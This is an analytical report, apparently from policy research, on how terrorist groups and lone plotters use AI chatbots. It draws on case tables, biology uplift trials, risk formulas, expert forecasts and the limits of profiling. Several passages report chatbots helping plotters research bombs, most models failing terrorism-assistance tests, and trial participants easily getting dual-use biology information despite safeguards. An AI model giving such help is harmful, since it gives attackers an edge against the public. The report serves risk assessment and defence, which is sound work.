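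Bacon's last reason for al-Shabaab's delay is the least convincing, because ISWAP was also learning to use drones while it built its AI units. The airstrikes are a better explanation, though Bacon acknowledges she does not know everything al-Shabaab is doing. Analysts would have said much the same about Boko Haram before Juelich's study.

Researchers also disagree about how much AI changes what such groups can do. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article in CTC Sentinel, found limited evidence that AI significantly improves their operations. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effect will be cumulative, with groups relying on commercial and open-source tools. Bacon estimates the improvement at perhaps 10 or 20 per cent for established organisations and thinks the bigger unknown is how groups founded in the AI era will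 develop. Juelich agrees that most gains so far are small but thinks they can add up until a group solves a problem it previously could not. She was told this happened with ISWAP's drones.

### Plots by individuals and small cells

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, has collected cases in which AI helped with an attack rather than with propaganda. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) analyses twelve violent plots supported by chatbots and identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025.

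The table lists six publicly reported cases from 2025 and 2026, one of them in India. They differ in motive, and not all are terrorism in the usual sense.

| Case | Organisation behind the user | Reported use of AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel | None known | Questions while planning | Attacker died, seven people slightly hurt |
| Bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California | None, but one associate supplied materials | Research on explosives | Attacker died, four people hurt |
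| Bomb on subway tracks in New York | None known | Help with making the bomb, by the suspect's account | Arrest |
| Explosion near the Red Fort in New Delhi | A cell aligned with al-Qaeda | Research on bomb-making | Deadly attack |
| School shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada | None known | Use that OpenAI staff linked to possible violence | Deadly attack |
| Suspected plot against a school, Montreal | None reported | Alleged use in planning | Arrest before any attack |

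The New Delhi cell is the clearest case of AI use by a group linked to a wider movement. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that its members used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the explosion in November 2025. Indian investigators said the cell included several doctors, so its members were used to finding and judging technical information and might have found what they needed without a chatbot.

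The Las Vegas attacker, a serving US Army special forces soldier, also had relevant training. The Palm Springs bomber had help from a man he met online, who sent him materials and, according to federal prosecutors, spent time experimenting with him. In both cases AI was one of several sources of help. The teenager arrested in Montreal in August 2026 may be more typical of the people who worry the police, but few details of that case are public.

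A database of 2025 plots described in Small Wars Journal lists three ways AI helped: teaching plotters about subjects such as security and explosives, helping them picture the planned attack, and refining their tactics through conversation. An ordinary search engine can do much of the teaching. Refining tactics through conversation is newer, since a chatbot answers follow-up questions and an isolated person may have nobody else to ask. But evidence that someone received an answer does not show that the answer was correct, or that the plot would have failed without it. GNET notes that AI's specific impact in such cases is difficult to determine, and the suspect in New York said only that he had "used AI". Controlled trials are better suited to measuring how much difference AI makes.

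Tests have found that many chatbots will help with terrorism-related requests, and three in five models failed one such test, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

### Why using a chatbot is weak evidence

More than a billion people use AI, so it is hardly surprising when someone planning an attack does too. Suppose that half of all adults in a country use chatbots, compared with 70 per cent of those planning an attack. Chatbot users are then 1.4 times as likely as adults in general to be planning an attack. If one adult in a million is planning an attack, so are 1.4 in a million chatbot users, which makes chatbot use useless for identifying attackers.

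A rise in the number of plots involving AI can be misleading. If there are 50 plots a year and the share of plotters who use chatbots rises from 20 to 60 per cent, the number of plots involving AI triples from 10 to 30, even if AI caused or improved none of them. Investigators could have written similar reports about plotters who used search engines or smartphones.

ICCT's count of plots involving AI looks low. ICCT found at least eleven across Europe and North America in almost two years, while Europol recorded 58 completed, failed and foiled terrorist attacks in the European Union alone in 2024. Plotters may use chatbots less than other people do, but a more likely explanation is that police seldom publish what they find on a suspect's phone.

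The known cases also overrepresent careless people. If 70 of 100 plotters who use AI are careless and 30 are careful, and police identify 60 per cent of the careless ones and 10 per cent of the careful ones, the known cases will include 42 careless plotters and three careful ones. Careless plotters will then make up 93 per cent of the known cases but only 70 per cent of the total. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home also leaves no record with an AI company, so the known cases probably overstate the share who use commercial chatbots.

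Investigators usually also learn when successful attackers used AI, because they search the attackers' devices afterwards. The people most likely to be missing from the record are those who asked a chatbot for help and then gave up, perhaps because the answers were useless. Without data on them, researchers cannot know what share of AI-assisted plots succeed.

Signs of organised adoption are more informative than ordinary chatbot use, because very few people have a team that answers commanders' questions, a budget for subscriptions and rules about who may use them. But outsiders can seldom see these signs, while ordinary chatbot use appears in court files. The public record therefore makes AI misuse look mainly like a problem of lone attackers in Western countries, although the most extensive documented use took place in north-eastern Nigeria.

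### Which explanations would have picked out these users

According to Broekaret and Clarke's summary of a theory by the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin, violent extremists usually adopt technologies that are cheap, simple, easy to obtain and hide, and available commercially. Chatbots fit this description very well. The theory correctly predicts that extremists would use them, but it can't predict which groups would, since all of them can obtain the same product.

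Grievances do not distinguish these groups either. Boko Haram has fought the Nigerian state since 2009, and its grievances do not explain why it took up AI around 2023. Al-Shabaab also has many grievances. Religious ideology does not distinguish the groups because all of them are jihadist. Within Nigeria, ISWAP and JAS disagree enough to fight each other, yet both built AI units.

Organisational capacity predicts AI use somewhat better. Boko Haram had camps where people could train, money for subscriptions, and a reputation for adapting quickly. But al-Shabaab is also large, well funded and experienced, so an analyst who ranked the groups by capacity in 2022 would have had no reason to put Boko Haram first.

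Alliance ties fit the Nigerian case best, since both factions say that outside contacts trained them. Counting allies would not have been enough to predict AI use, because al-Shabaab also had useful partners. Its Houthi contacts taught it about drones, the technology it is now trying to spread through its ranks. This supports the idea that what an ally can teach matters more than how many allies a group has. But the comparison covers only two movements. Juelich learned about the training from people whose factions had received it, and a group that taught itself to use AI would be easier to overlook.

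Most of these explanations hardly apply to individuals. A person acting alone has no alliances or organisation, and the grievances and beliefs are far too common to identify anyone. A screen based on education and training would have flagged the soldier in Las Vegas and the doctors in New Delhi, but also millions of harmless soldiers and doctors. VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) introduces a comparison of four categories of threat actor, which could help show whether people with no political aim use AI differently from committed extremists.

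A person's questions to a chatbot are a more specific signal than their identity. beSpacific's *Killer Apps* recounts that OpenAI staff had flagged the Tumbler Ridge suspect's use of ChatGPT and that the company banned the account months before the shooting, without telling the police. Judging how good that warning was, however obvious it looks in hindsight, would require knowing how many other people OpenAI had flagged for similar conversations and how many of them later hurt anyone.

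## Whether AI can do the work of an organisation

AI may be a substitute for an organisation when a man plans a bombing alone, doing work that would once have taken several people. For Boko Haram's AI units, the same chatbot is a complement, because it makes an existing organisation better at what it already does.

If AI mainly substitutes for an organisation, many more individuals and small cells will adopt dangerous technologies, and a group's allies, skills and territory will be less reliable predictors of what it can do. If AI is mainly a complement to organisations, much the same kinds of group will adopt these technologies as before, but they will be more effective. The invented figures below give the chance that an attempt at a difficult attack succeeds.

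| | Without AI | AI as a substitute | AI as a complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| Organised group | 20% | 22% | 40% |

Without AI, the group is 20 times as likely to succeed as the individual. If AI substitutes for an organisation, that ratio falls to about two. If AI complements an organisation, the ratio stays at 20, but the gap between their chances of success widens from 19 to 38 percentage points. If 100 individuals and five groups try, individuals account for half of the expected successes both without AI and with AI as a complement, but about 90 per cent with AI as a substitute.

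### The argument for substitution

Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, predicts that AI, together with better robots and sensors, will let "ever-smaller groups of people" use targeted violence effectively and from a distance. Applied to unconventional weapons, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Past attempts failed mainly because the people involved lacked expertise or could not coordinate the work.
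2. Capable AI models supply both.
3. No other barrier is as hard to overcome.
4. Therefore individuals will succeed where only strong groups could before, and the features of groups that used to predict adoption will lose their value.

The first premise is reasonable for biological weapons. Even *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, which is sceptical about AI's effects, attributes the rarity of chemical, biological and radiological attacks largely to the difficulty of making and using the weapons. The premise is much weaker for crude chemical weapons, because most of those who tried to produce them succeeded.

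A lack of "expertise" can also mean several kinds of failure, and advice would not have prevented all of them. Aum Shinrikyo's leaders ignored failed animal tests, and they could have ignored a chatbot's advice too. Kempkey and colleagues add that bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades without causing a surge in sophisticated attacks, which suggests that knowledge is rarely the only thing plotters lack.

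### Trials of written and computer work

Researchers can test the second premise with uplift trials, which compare people who have access to AI models with people who have only ordinary internet search. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The study used eight sets of difficult questions and computer tasks relevant to biosecurity, the longest of which took up to 13 hours.

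Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds, could program, and usually did one long task each, either with AI or without it.

Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI beat experts who could search the internet but not use AI on three of the four question sets the experts had attempted. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting relevant information despite the models' safeguards.

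The effect is large, but the evidence has limits. Only ten people answered the written questions, and some participants had experience of evaluating AI models, which most novices lack. The experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, so beating them is less impressive than it sounds. A fourfold increase could also be from 5 to 20 per cent or from 20 to 80, and the ratio alone does not show which.

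The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, which could support either side. If novices waste some of a model's ability, people who know the subject should gain more, which favours groups that already have specialists. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. But if a model works well unsupervised, its user needs less expertise.

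### Trials in the laboratory

The largest laboratory trial found much less uplift. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, to work with or without AI for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Both groups could search the internet, and neither had an instructor. Participants attempted five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence.

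Of the 77 people with AI, four (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group still made somewhat better progress. It had the higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored, and on one core task its members succeeded about six days sooner. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a lower success rate with AI) to 2.62.

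So few people completed the core tasks that, even if AI had doubled the odds of completion, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. The result makes a very large effect unlikely for mid-2025 models, but a moderate one remains quite possible.

Most other trials have been much smaller. The table combines the two studies above with three from a comparison of such research in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

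| Trial | Participants | Type of work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning exercise, 2024 | 15 teams | Written plans | No significant difference |
| Anthropic trial, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| Pilot trial, 2025 | 10 people | Laboratory | AI group did better, but too few people to be sure |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 people | Written and computer tasks | About four times as accurate with AI |
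| Hong and colleagues | 153 people | Laboratory | No significant difference on the core tasks |

### Why the two kinds of trial disagree

Experts usually write the questions in a written test, using the right technical terms, and every question has a known answer. In a laboratory, a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it well enough for a model to help, and recognise bad advice. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people with AI became less convinced over the eight weeks that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

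Some skills are also easier to show than to describe. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test based on 100 routine laboratory tasks, partly because questions built from published charts and images may leave out the failed experiments and conflicting observations of everyday work.

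AI's effect on a long project depends mostly on whether it helps with the hardest step. Suppose that a project has ten steps, and that a novice has a 90 per cent chance of completing each of the first nine but only a 5 per cent chance of completing the last. The chance of finishing is about 2 per cent. If AI made the first nine steps certain, the chance would rise only to 5 per cent, whereas raising the last step from 5 to 50 per cent would bring it to 19 per cent. Good advice on most steps can therefore have little visible effect on the outcome, and a new model that helps with the hardest step can suddenly raise the chance of success.

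### How quickly the results go out of date

Some failures in the 2025 trial came from bad advice that newer models no longer give. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one core task, participants first had to choose materials, which they could do entirely on a computer.

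By the original count, 56 people in the AI group requested the right materials, and 12 of them (21 per cent) completed the task. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate on the practical part could be as high as 41 per cent. Those 29 may have been more able in general, so better advice might not have raised the others to the same rate. But many failures that looked like a lack of practical skill began with wrong advice. The models of 2026 are also better at answering badly written questions, so a repeat of the trial would probably find more uplift.

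Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, according to one of its leaders in reflections published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026). The results appeared about six months after the last session, and the best models are now several generations newer. The trial is still a useful record of what novices can do without AI, but it probably underestimates what they could do with a current model.

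Experts have also overestimated how well novices with AI would do. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with good track records before the trial's results were known. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. The virologists' median was 40 per cent. After learning the results, respondents expected a success rate of 7 per cent if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. Those forecasts look low if bad advice caused as many failures as the notebooks suggest.

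Some newer trials are too small or too narrow to settle the question. The AI company Reflection tested whether its model Beam gave novices more help than a rival model, Kimi K3, in planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges a small sample with one extreme result, yet concludes that neither model gives novices material help. A comparison between two models can't support that conclusion by itself, because it shows only whether one helps more than the other. If every developer compared its model with the latest rival, each increase in risk could look negligible while the total risk kept growing.

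### Practical skill, materials, secrecy and motive

The third premise is that expertise and coordination hold plotters back more than anything else does. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, give the best reply to the view that practical skill is a lasting obstacle. They distinguish routine laboratory work, which people can learn in weeks or months, from expert judgement, such as diagnosing an unfamiliar failure, which can take years. In their view, some biological misuse would require only routine laboratory work. They also cite an estimate that American students earned 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

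But if so many people already have the skills, a shortage of skill can't be the main reason that biological attacks are so rare, which is a problem for the substitution argument. Almost no one with the training wants to misuse it, and AI doesn't change that. A defender of the argument could answer that the few people who do want to kill on a large scale seldom have a biology degree, so AI could matter a great deal even if it gave only a few of them the skills.

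Advice alone can't overcome a lack of materials. Hong and colleagues provided a working laboratory and everything the participants needed, so their trial did not test whether novices could have set up a laboratory themselves. A group may have front companies or supplies from an ally, while an individual usually has to buy materials personally. Money is less of an obstacle, at least for crude weapons.

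The best support for the argument that AI can substitute for an organisation is that a plot involving fewer people is easier to keep secret. If each of ten people has an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing a project, the project has about a 60 per cent chance of staying secret, compared with 95 per cent if only one person is involved. Kempkey and colleagues point out that a plotter can use AI as a mentor without confiding in anyone. But conversations with a commercial model can also leave evidence or give the authorities early warning.

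Organisations also give people reasons to act. According to an article in International Policy Digest, extremist groups defined doctrine, settled disputes and told followers what their cause required. Someone working alone has to find their own conviction and sustain it through months of failure. A chatbot might provide some of the companionship a group would offer. Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him at Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021, had talked to a chatbot "girlfriend" about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth.

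RSIS's *When AI Agents Recruit* argues that lone actors could now use AI agents to spread extremist beliefs, work that groups used to do. But if an agent found accomplices, its user would lose the advantage in secrecy that comes from working alone.

Forecasters also seem to think skill is only one of several barriers. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a new trial in which 25 per cent of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5 per cent of those without it. This fivefold difference raised their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, little more than double. The estimate includes laboratory accidents, which may be one reason it did not rise further.

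### AI agents and open-weight models

Unlike chatbots, which give advice, AI agents can carry out a long series of tasks with little supervision, so they could take over some of the coordination that an organisation provides. They might also help novices more than chatbots do, since novices in the written trials often did worse than the models alone. Hacking is the clearest example so far, because an agent can do most of the work on a computer. Kempkey and colleagues expect agents to narrow the gap between planning and carrying out other attacks, but note that agents can't yet get past purchase screening or strong physical security on their own.

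AI agents have begun to run laboratory experiments. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where agents turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments and operate the equipment. Its users need less practical skill than they would elsewhere. But people built the laboratory, prepared its supplies, fixed some breakdowns and interpreted some results. The demonstrations did not involve cells or animals, and the researchers did not test whether novices could use the system for dangerous work. Anyone using such a laboratory still depends on an organisation, though not necessarily their own, and its staff could refuse a suspicious request.

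AI might also replace some of what allies provide. Iran spent four decades building its network of armed groups through training, money and personal contact, and Kempkey and colleagues suggest that AI could shorten this process for other states by handling routine communication and logistics. They have little confidence in this prediction because they know of no case where AI has made such cooperation possible. Armed groups also have to trust each other, and better logistics would not create that trust.

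Open-weight models make secrecy easier. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor use, suspend accounts and improve its safeguards. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, explains that developers can no longer do these things once people have downloaded a model, and cites an estimate that open-weight models are six months to a year behind the best closed ones. Company monitoring may therefore protect against misuse of any particular capability only temporarily.

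Open-weight models could help groups as well as individuals. The largest ones require expensive hardware and some technical skill to run, and a group with technical staff can more easily adapt one to its needs. Because developers can't withdraw a model after releasing it, Zhang recommends that before release they specify what kind of person or group each safety test represents, including its organisational capacity, prior knowledge and money.

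### Individuals and groups compared

Trials that include only individual novices can't show whether AI is a substitute for an organisation or a complement to one. A better design would compare individuals and teams, each with and without AI. If individuals with AI matched teams without it, AI would be a substitute. If AI improved the teams' results more than the individuals', it would be a complement. Both could happen in the same trial, because individuals with AI might match teams without it while teams with AI moved further ahead. Such trials would be difficult to run because, according to reflections published by METR, expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define in new research than in established procedures.

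Terrorist organisations' use of AI so far fits the complement view better. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Islamic State has circulated a guide to AI tools among its supporters and trains people in person. Members of an established organisation may therefore get better instruction than other users, even with a product that almost anyone can use.

In their CSIS brief on AI and terrorism, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian expect more continuity than change. According to HSToday's *Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Terrorism by Expanding Existing Threats*, the trends they expect AI to reinforce include violence by lone actors. Their forecast is therefore compatible with AI doing some of the work of an organisation.

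Those who expect AI to substitute for an organisation can accept that organised groups will benefit more from it. A dangerous attack requires a certain level of ability, and an individual who reaches that level is a threat even if groups are more capable. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Their evidence is a set of examples of what models can do, which is weaker than a trial in which people try to follow the guidance. But the laboratory results are already out of date, so sceptics have no strong evidence that current models fall short.

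Substituting AI for an organisation would affect some group-level predictors more than others. Because capacity seems to matter more for success than for pursuit, the first sign of substitution should be individuals completing projects at which they used to fail. Alliances might matter less if a model can replace an ally's trainer, although Boko Haram's factions learned to use AI from outside trainers.

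## Forecasting who will misuse capable AI models

Whether AI replaces organisations or strengthens them is only one of the things a forecast depends on. It also matters how many people want to do harm, how often they try and how much damage they do when they succeed. Risk analysts usually estimate these parts separately and multiply them:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × harm per success

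Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply this formula to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Following the procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), they first estimated the harm attackers would do with little or no AI, then how each part of the formula would change as models scored higher on tests of hacking ability. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied figures for one kind of attack, and the team used language models to simulate experts for all nine.

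In seven of the nine cases, the best AI of the time raised the expected harm. No single part of the formula accounted for most of the increase, and AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

The experts disagreed much more about the number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent, while the number of attackers has no such limit. But most tests of AI models provide evidence about the chance of success, so they do little to reduce the largest uncertainties in the forecast.

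### Which conditions affect which part

The structural conditions that researchers have studied affect different parts of the formula, and the evidence is better for some parts than for others.

| Part | Conditions most likely to affect it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Ethnic exclusion, discrimination, armed conflict | Reasonable for violent groups, poor for individuals |
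| Attempts per actor | Alliances, a leader's personal interest, profit | Good for profit in cybercrime; consistent for alliances, but the cause is uncertain |
| Chance of success | Organisational capacity, trainers, access to materials | Good in case studies, weak in statistics |
| Harm per success | The actor's aims and capacity, fear of losing supporters or a sponsor | Weak, because very few attacks have caused mass casualties |

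The table leaves out religious ideology because the studies contradict each other on it. It also leaves out poverty, which helps predict civil war but not the pursuit of unconventional weapons.

Kempkey and colleagues use a similar formula for catastrophic terrorism. They see a realistic possibility that AI help with planning will soon raise both the number of attempts and the chance of success, but think it unlikely to make attacks more severe in the near term. They judge only the direction of each change, so a "likely" increase could still be tiny.

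### A worked example with groups and individuals

The invented figures below compare 50 organised groups with 10,000 hostile individuals. In a given year, 2 per cent of the groups and 0.1 per cent of the individuals attempt a difficult attack, so groups make one attempt and individuals make ten. Groups succeed in 10 per cent of their attempts and individuals in 0.1 per cent.

| Expected successes per year | Organised groups | Individuals |
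|---|---|---|
| At the starting rates | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| If AI doubles both success rates | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| If AI raises only the individuals' success rate, to 3% | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Doubling both success rates doubles the danger, but groups still succeed ten times as often as individuals. If only the individuals' rate rises, they overtake groups once it passes 1 per cent, and at 3 per cent they would succeed about once every three years. A 1 per cent success rate looks harmless in a laboratory trial and would be hard to distinguish from zero with a few dozen participants.

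Severity can reverse the order again. If a successful group killed 100 people on average and a successful individual killed ten, groups would cause ten expected deaths a year and individuals only three, even with the higher success rate. A government would then concentrate on individuals if it wanted to prevent as many attacks as possible, but on groups if it wanted to minimize deaths.

The example also assumes that the individuals who try are no more skilled than those who don't. If skilled people are more likely to try, multiplying the averages can greatly underestimate the number of successes. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 individuals are specialists, who have a 5 per cent chance of trying and a 5 per cent chance of succeeding if they do. For the other 9,900, both chances are 0.05 per cent. The overall averages are still about 0.1 per cent each, as in the original example. But the specialists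 alone make five attempts a year and can expect 0.25 successes, about 25 times the figure obtained by multiplying the averages. This is one reason the overrepresentation of engineers among violent Islamists matters for forecasting, whatever its cause.

### The choice of reference class

A reference class is the set of past events that a forecaster uses to estimate how often something will happen. No one has a direct count of people who would try to start an epidemic, so the estimated attempt rate depends largely on which reference class the forecaster chooses.

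Righetti (2025) tried several in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. The report covers attacks in which individuals, or groups of up to five, act without direction from an organisation and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The attempt rates for people with a science degree were as follows.

| Reference class | Attempts per million people per year |
|---|---|
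| Past CBRN cases in which the person might have chosen an epidemic | About 0.01 |
| Attempts by Americans to assassinate the US president | About 0.1 |
| People with relevant extreme beliefs, multiplied by how often extremists act | At least 0.00002 to 0.01 |
| Survey of experts and forecasters | At most 0.01 to 100 |

Switching from the CBRN cases to the assassination attempts multiplies the forecast by ten, even though the evidence about AI and biology is the same. Righetti treated the survey answers as an upper bound, because some seemed unreasonably high and may have come from people who misread the question. The final estimate was 0.03 for people with a science degree and 0.3 for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology.

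None of these classes fits well. Killing a president is a familiar crime with an obvious target, while an epidemic would kill people the attacker cares about. The CBRN cases are closer, but they include only attempts that became public. The United States has had about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that the true rate was more than ten a year. Attempt rates also rise and fall over time. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, so an average from one decade could be badly wrong for the next.

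Data on success are somewhat better. Righetti found that 263 of 581 recorded attempts to obtain a CBRN weapon succeeded, or 45 per cent. Individuals made 82 of those attempts and succeeded in 21, or 26 per cent, so everyone else succeeded about 48 per cent of the time, nearly twice as often. In the worked example, groups are 100 times as likely as individuals to succeed. These ratios are compatible because the advantage of belonging to a group depends heavily on what counts as success, and obtaining a crude poison is much easier than carrying out a sophisticated attack.

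Righetti then estimated what would happen if AI helped many more people to do the laboratory work and plan an attack. The number of people able to produce a dangerous virus would rise elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, and the annual chance of an epidemic would rise about sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. The chance would rise less than the number because most of the newly capable people have little training in biology, and Righetti assumes that such people are less likely to try. The 90 per cent ranges for the annual chance are wide and overlap. The range is 0.02 to 1.4 per cent without this help from AI and 0.15 to 13 per cent with it.

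### Published forecasts

Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) reviewed Righetti's report and made their own estimates. Their medians were similar to Righetti's, at 0.1 per cent without the new AI capabilities and 0.6 per cent with them. This agreement is weaker support for Righetti's estimates than it appears, because the report they reviewed already contained those estimates.

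Other forecasts cover different outcomes, so their figures can't be compared directly.

| Who made the forecast, and when | Outcome | Median or typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Security experts, 2005 | A CBRN attack within five years | 50% |
| Biology and biosecurity experts, published July 2025 | A human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people, in 2028 | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI gains certain abilities |
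| Experts and superforecasters, before and after the results of the 2025 laboratory trial | A human-caused outbreak with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, in 2028 | 0.3% before, 0.2% after |
| AI experts, May to June 2026 | An AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, by the end of 2050 | 62% |
| AI experts, May to June 2026 | Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion with slow AI progress, $70 billion with rapid progress |

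In a 2005 survey by the US senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of a CBRN attack within five years at 50 per cent. Whether that was too high or too low depends on what counts as an attack. START's data include about eight uses of CBRN weapons a year, so if any use counts, an attack was almost certain. If the experts meant an attack that killed hundreds, 50 per cent was probably much too high.

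The July 2025 forecasts come from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a laboratory problem-solving test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

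The experts' own reasoning therefore implied a risk about five times their baseline. Yet the panel that Parry and colleagues later surveyed about a similar event still gave a median estimate of 0.3 per cent. The panels had different members, but the most likely explanation is that people overestimate how much a future test result will change their minds. A company that plans to tighten its safeguards when experts say the risk has risen should not expect a prompt warning.

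The later panel also disagreed widely, with the middle half of its estimates running from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. Sixty-five forecasters answered again after learning that AI had not helped novices complete the trial's core tasks. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. Their answers also moved closer together, but this may partly reflect conformity, because they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results.

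The forecasters behind the 62 per cent figure in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. They expected deliberate weaponisation by people less often, so the figure is mostly not a forecast of terrorism. The cybercrime forecasts are more useful because anyone can check them each year. Reported losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 with slow AI progress and $31 billion with rapid progress. Epidemic forecasts cannot be checked this way, because ten years would most likely pass without an epidemic whether the true annual risk were 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

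### Why most warnings would be wrong

A forecast of how many attacks to expect doesn't identify the attackers. Suppose that ten of 1,000 violent groups will adopt a dangerous technology, and that an indicator, perhaps based on alliances and past conduct, flags 80 per cent of the adopters and 10 per cent of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will adopt | 8 | 2 | 10 |
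| Will not adopt | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

Only eight of the 107 flagged groups, or about 7.5 per cent, are adopters. The indicator is still useful, because a flagged group is more than seven times as likely to adopt as the average group. An intelligence agency could reasonably ask an analyst to spend a day on each flagged group, but not treat all 107 as if they were building a weapon.

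A second indicator with the same accuracy would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. About 39 per cent of the groups flagged by both would be adopters, but requiring both flags would miss more than a third of all adopters. In practice the mistakes are likely to overlap, because well-connected groups also tend to be deadly and closely watched. Three indicators based on those traits may therefore be little more accurate than one.

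The same indicator would produce a far higher share of false alarms if applied to individuals. If one adult in a million is planning an attack, a country of 50 million adults has 50 plotters. The indicator would flag 40 of them along with about five million innocent people, so about one flag in 125,000 would be correct. For half its flags to be correct, it would have to flag fewer than one innocent person in a million. No trait identified in research on radicalisation or weapons is anywhere near that accurate.

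A watchlist therefore makes sense only when the list is short, the evidence is specific and a mistake does little harm. An AI company might ask a trained reviewer to read a flagged conversation, since a false alarm does little harm beyond some loss of privacy. Reporting the user to the police requires much stronger evidence, which plotters sometimes provide. In studies that Righetti cites, 26 per cent of lone attackers disclosed specific plans, and 76 per cent gave some kind of warning sign.

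Safeguards that apply to everyone avoid much of the problem because they don't require predicting who is dangerous. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert put the epidemic risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4 per cent with stronger protection of AI models and compulsory screening of customers and orders for synthetic genetic material. Screening also produces false alarms, but delaying a legitimate order does much less harm than putting an innocent person on a terrorism watchlist.

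### Profiling by religion or origin

Religion and national origin are poor indicators, although governments can often observe them easily. Suppose that 5 per cent of the same 50 million adults belong to a religious minority whose members are four times as likely as other people to be planning an attack, at four in a million instead of one. The minority would then include ten plotters among 2.5 million people, and the rest of the population would include about 48. Watching the whole minority would put almost 2.5 million innocent people under suspicion and miss more than four-fifths of the plotters.

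Even this example assumes a stronger and clearer link with religion than the research on unconventional weapons supports. A real statistical link would still not settle whether profiling people by religion or birthplace is ethical. People can avoid suspicion based on conduct by acting differently, but they can't reasonably be expected to give up a religion, and they can't change where they were born. Almost everyone harmed by such a profile has done nothing wrong.

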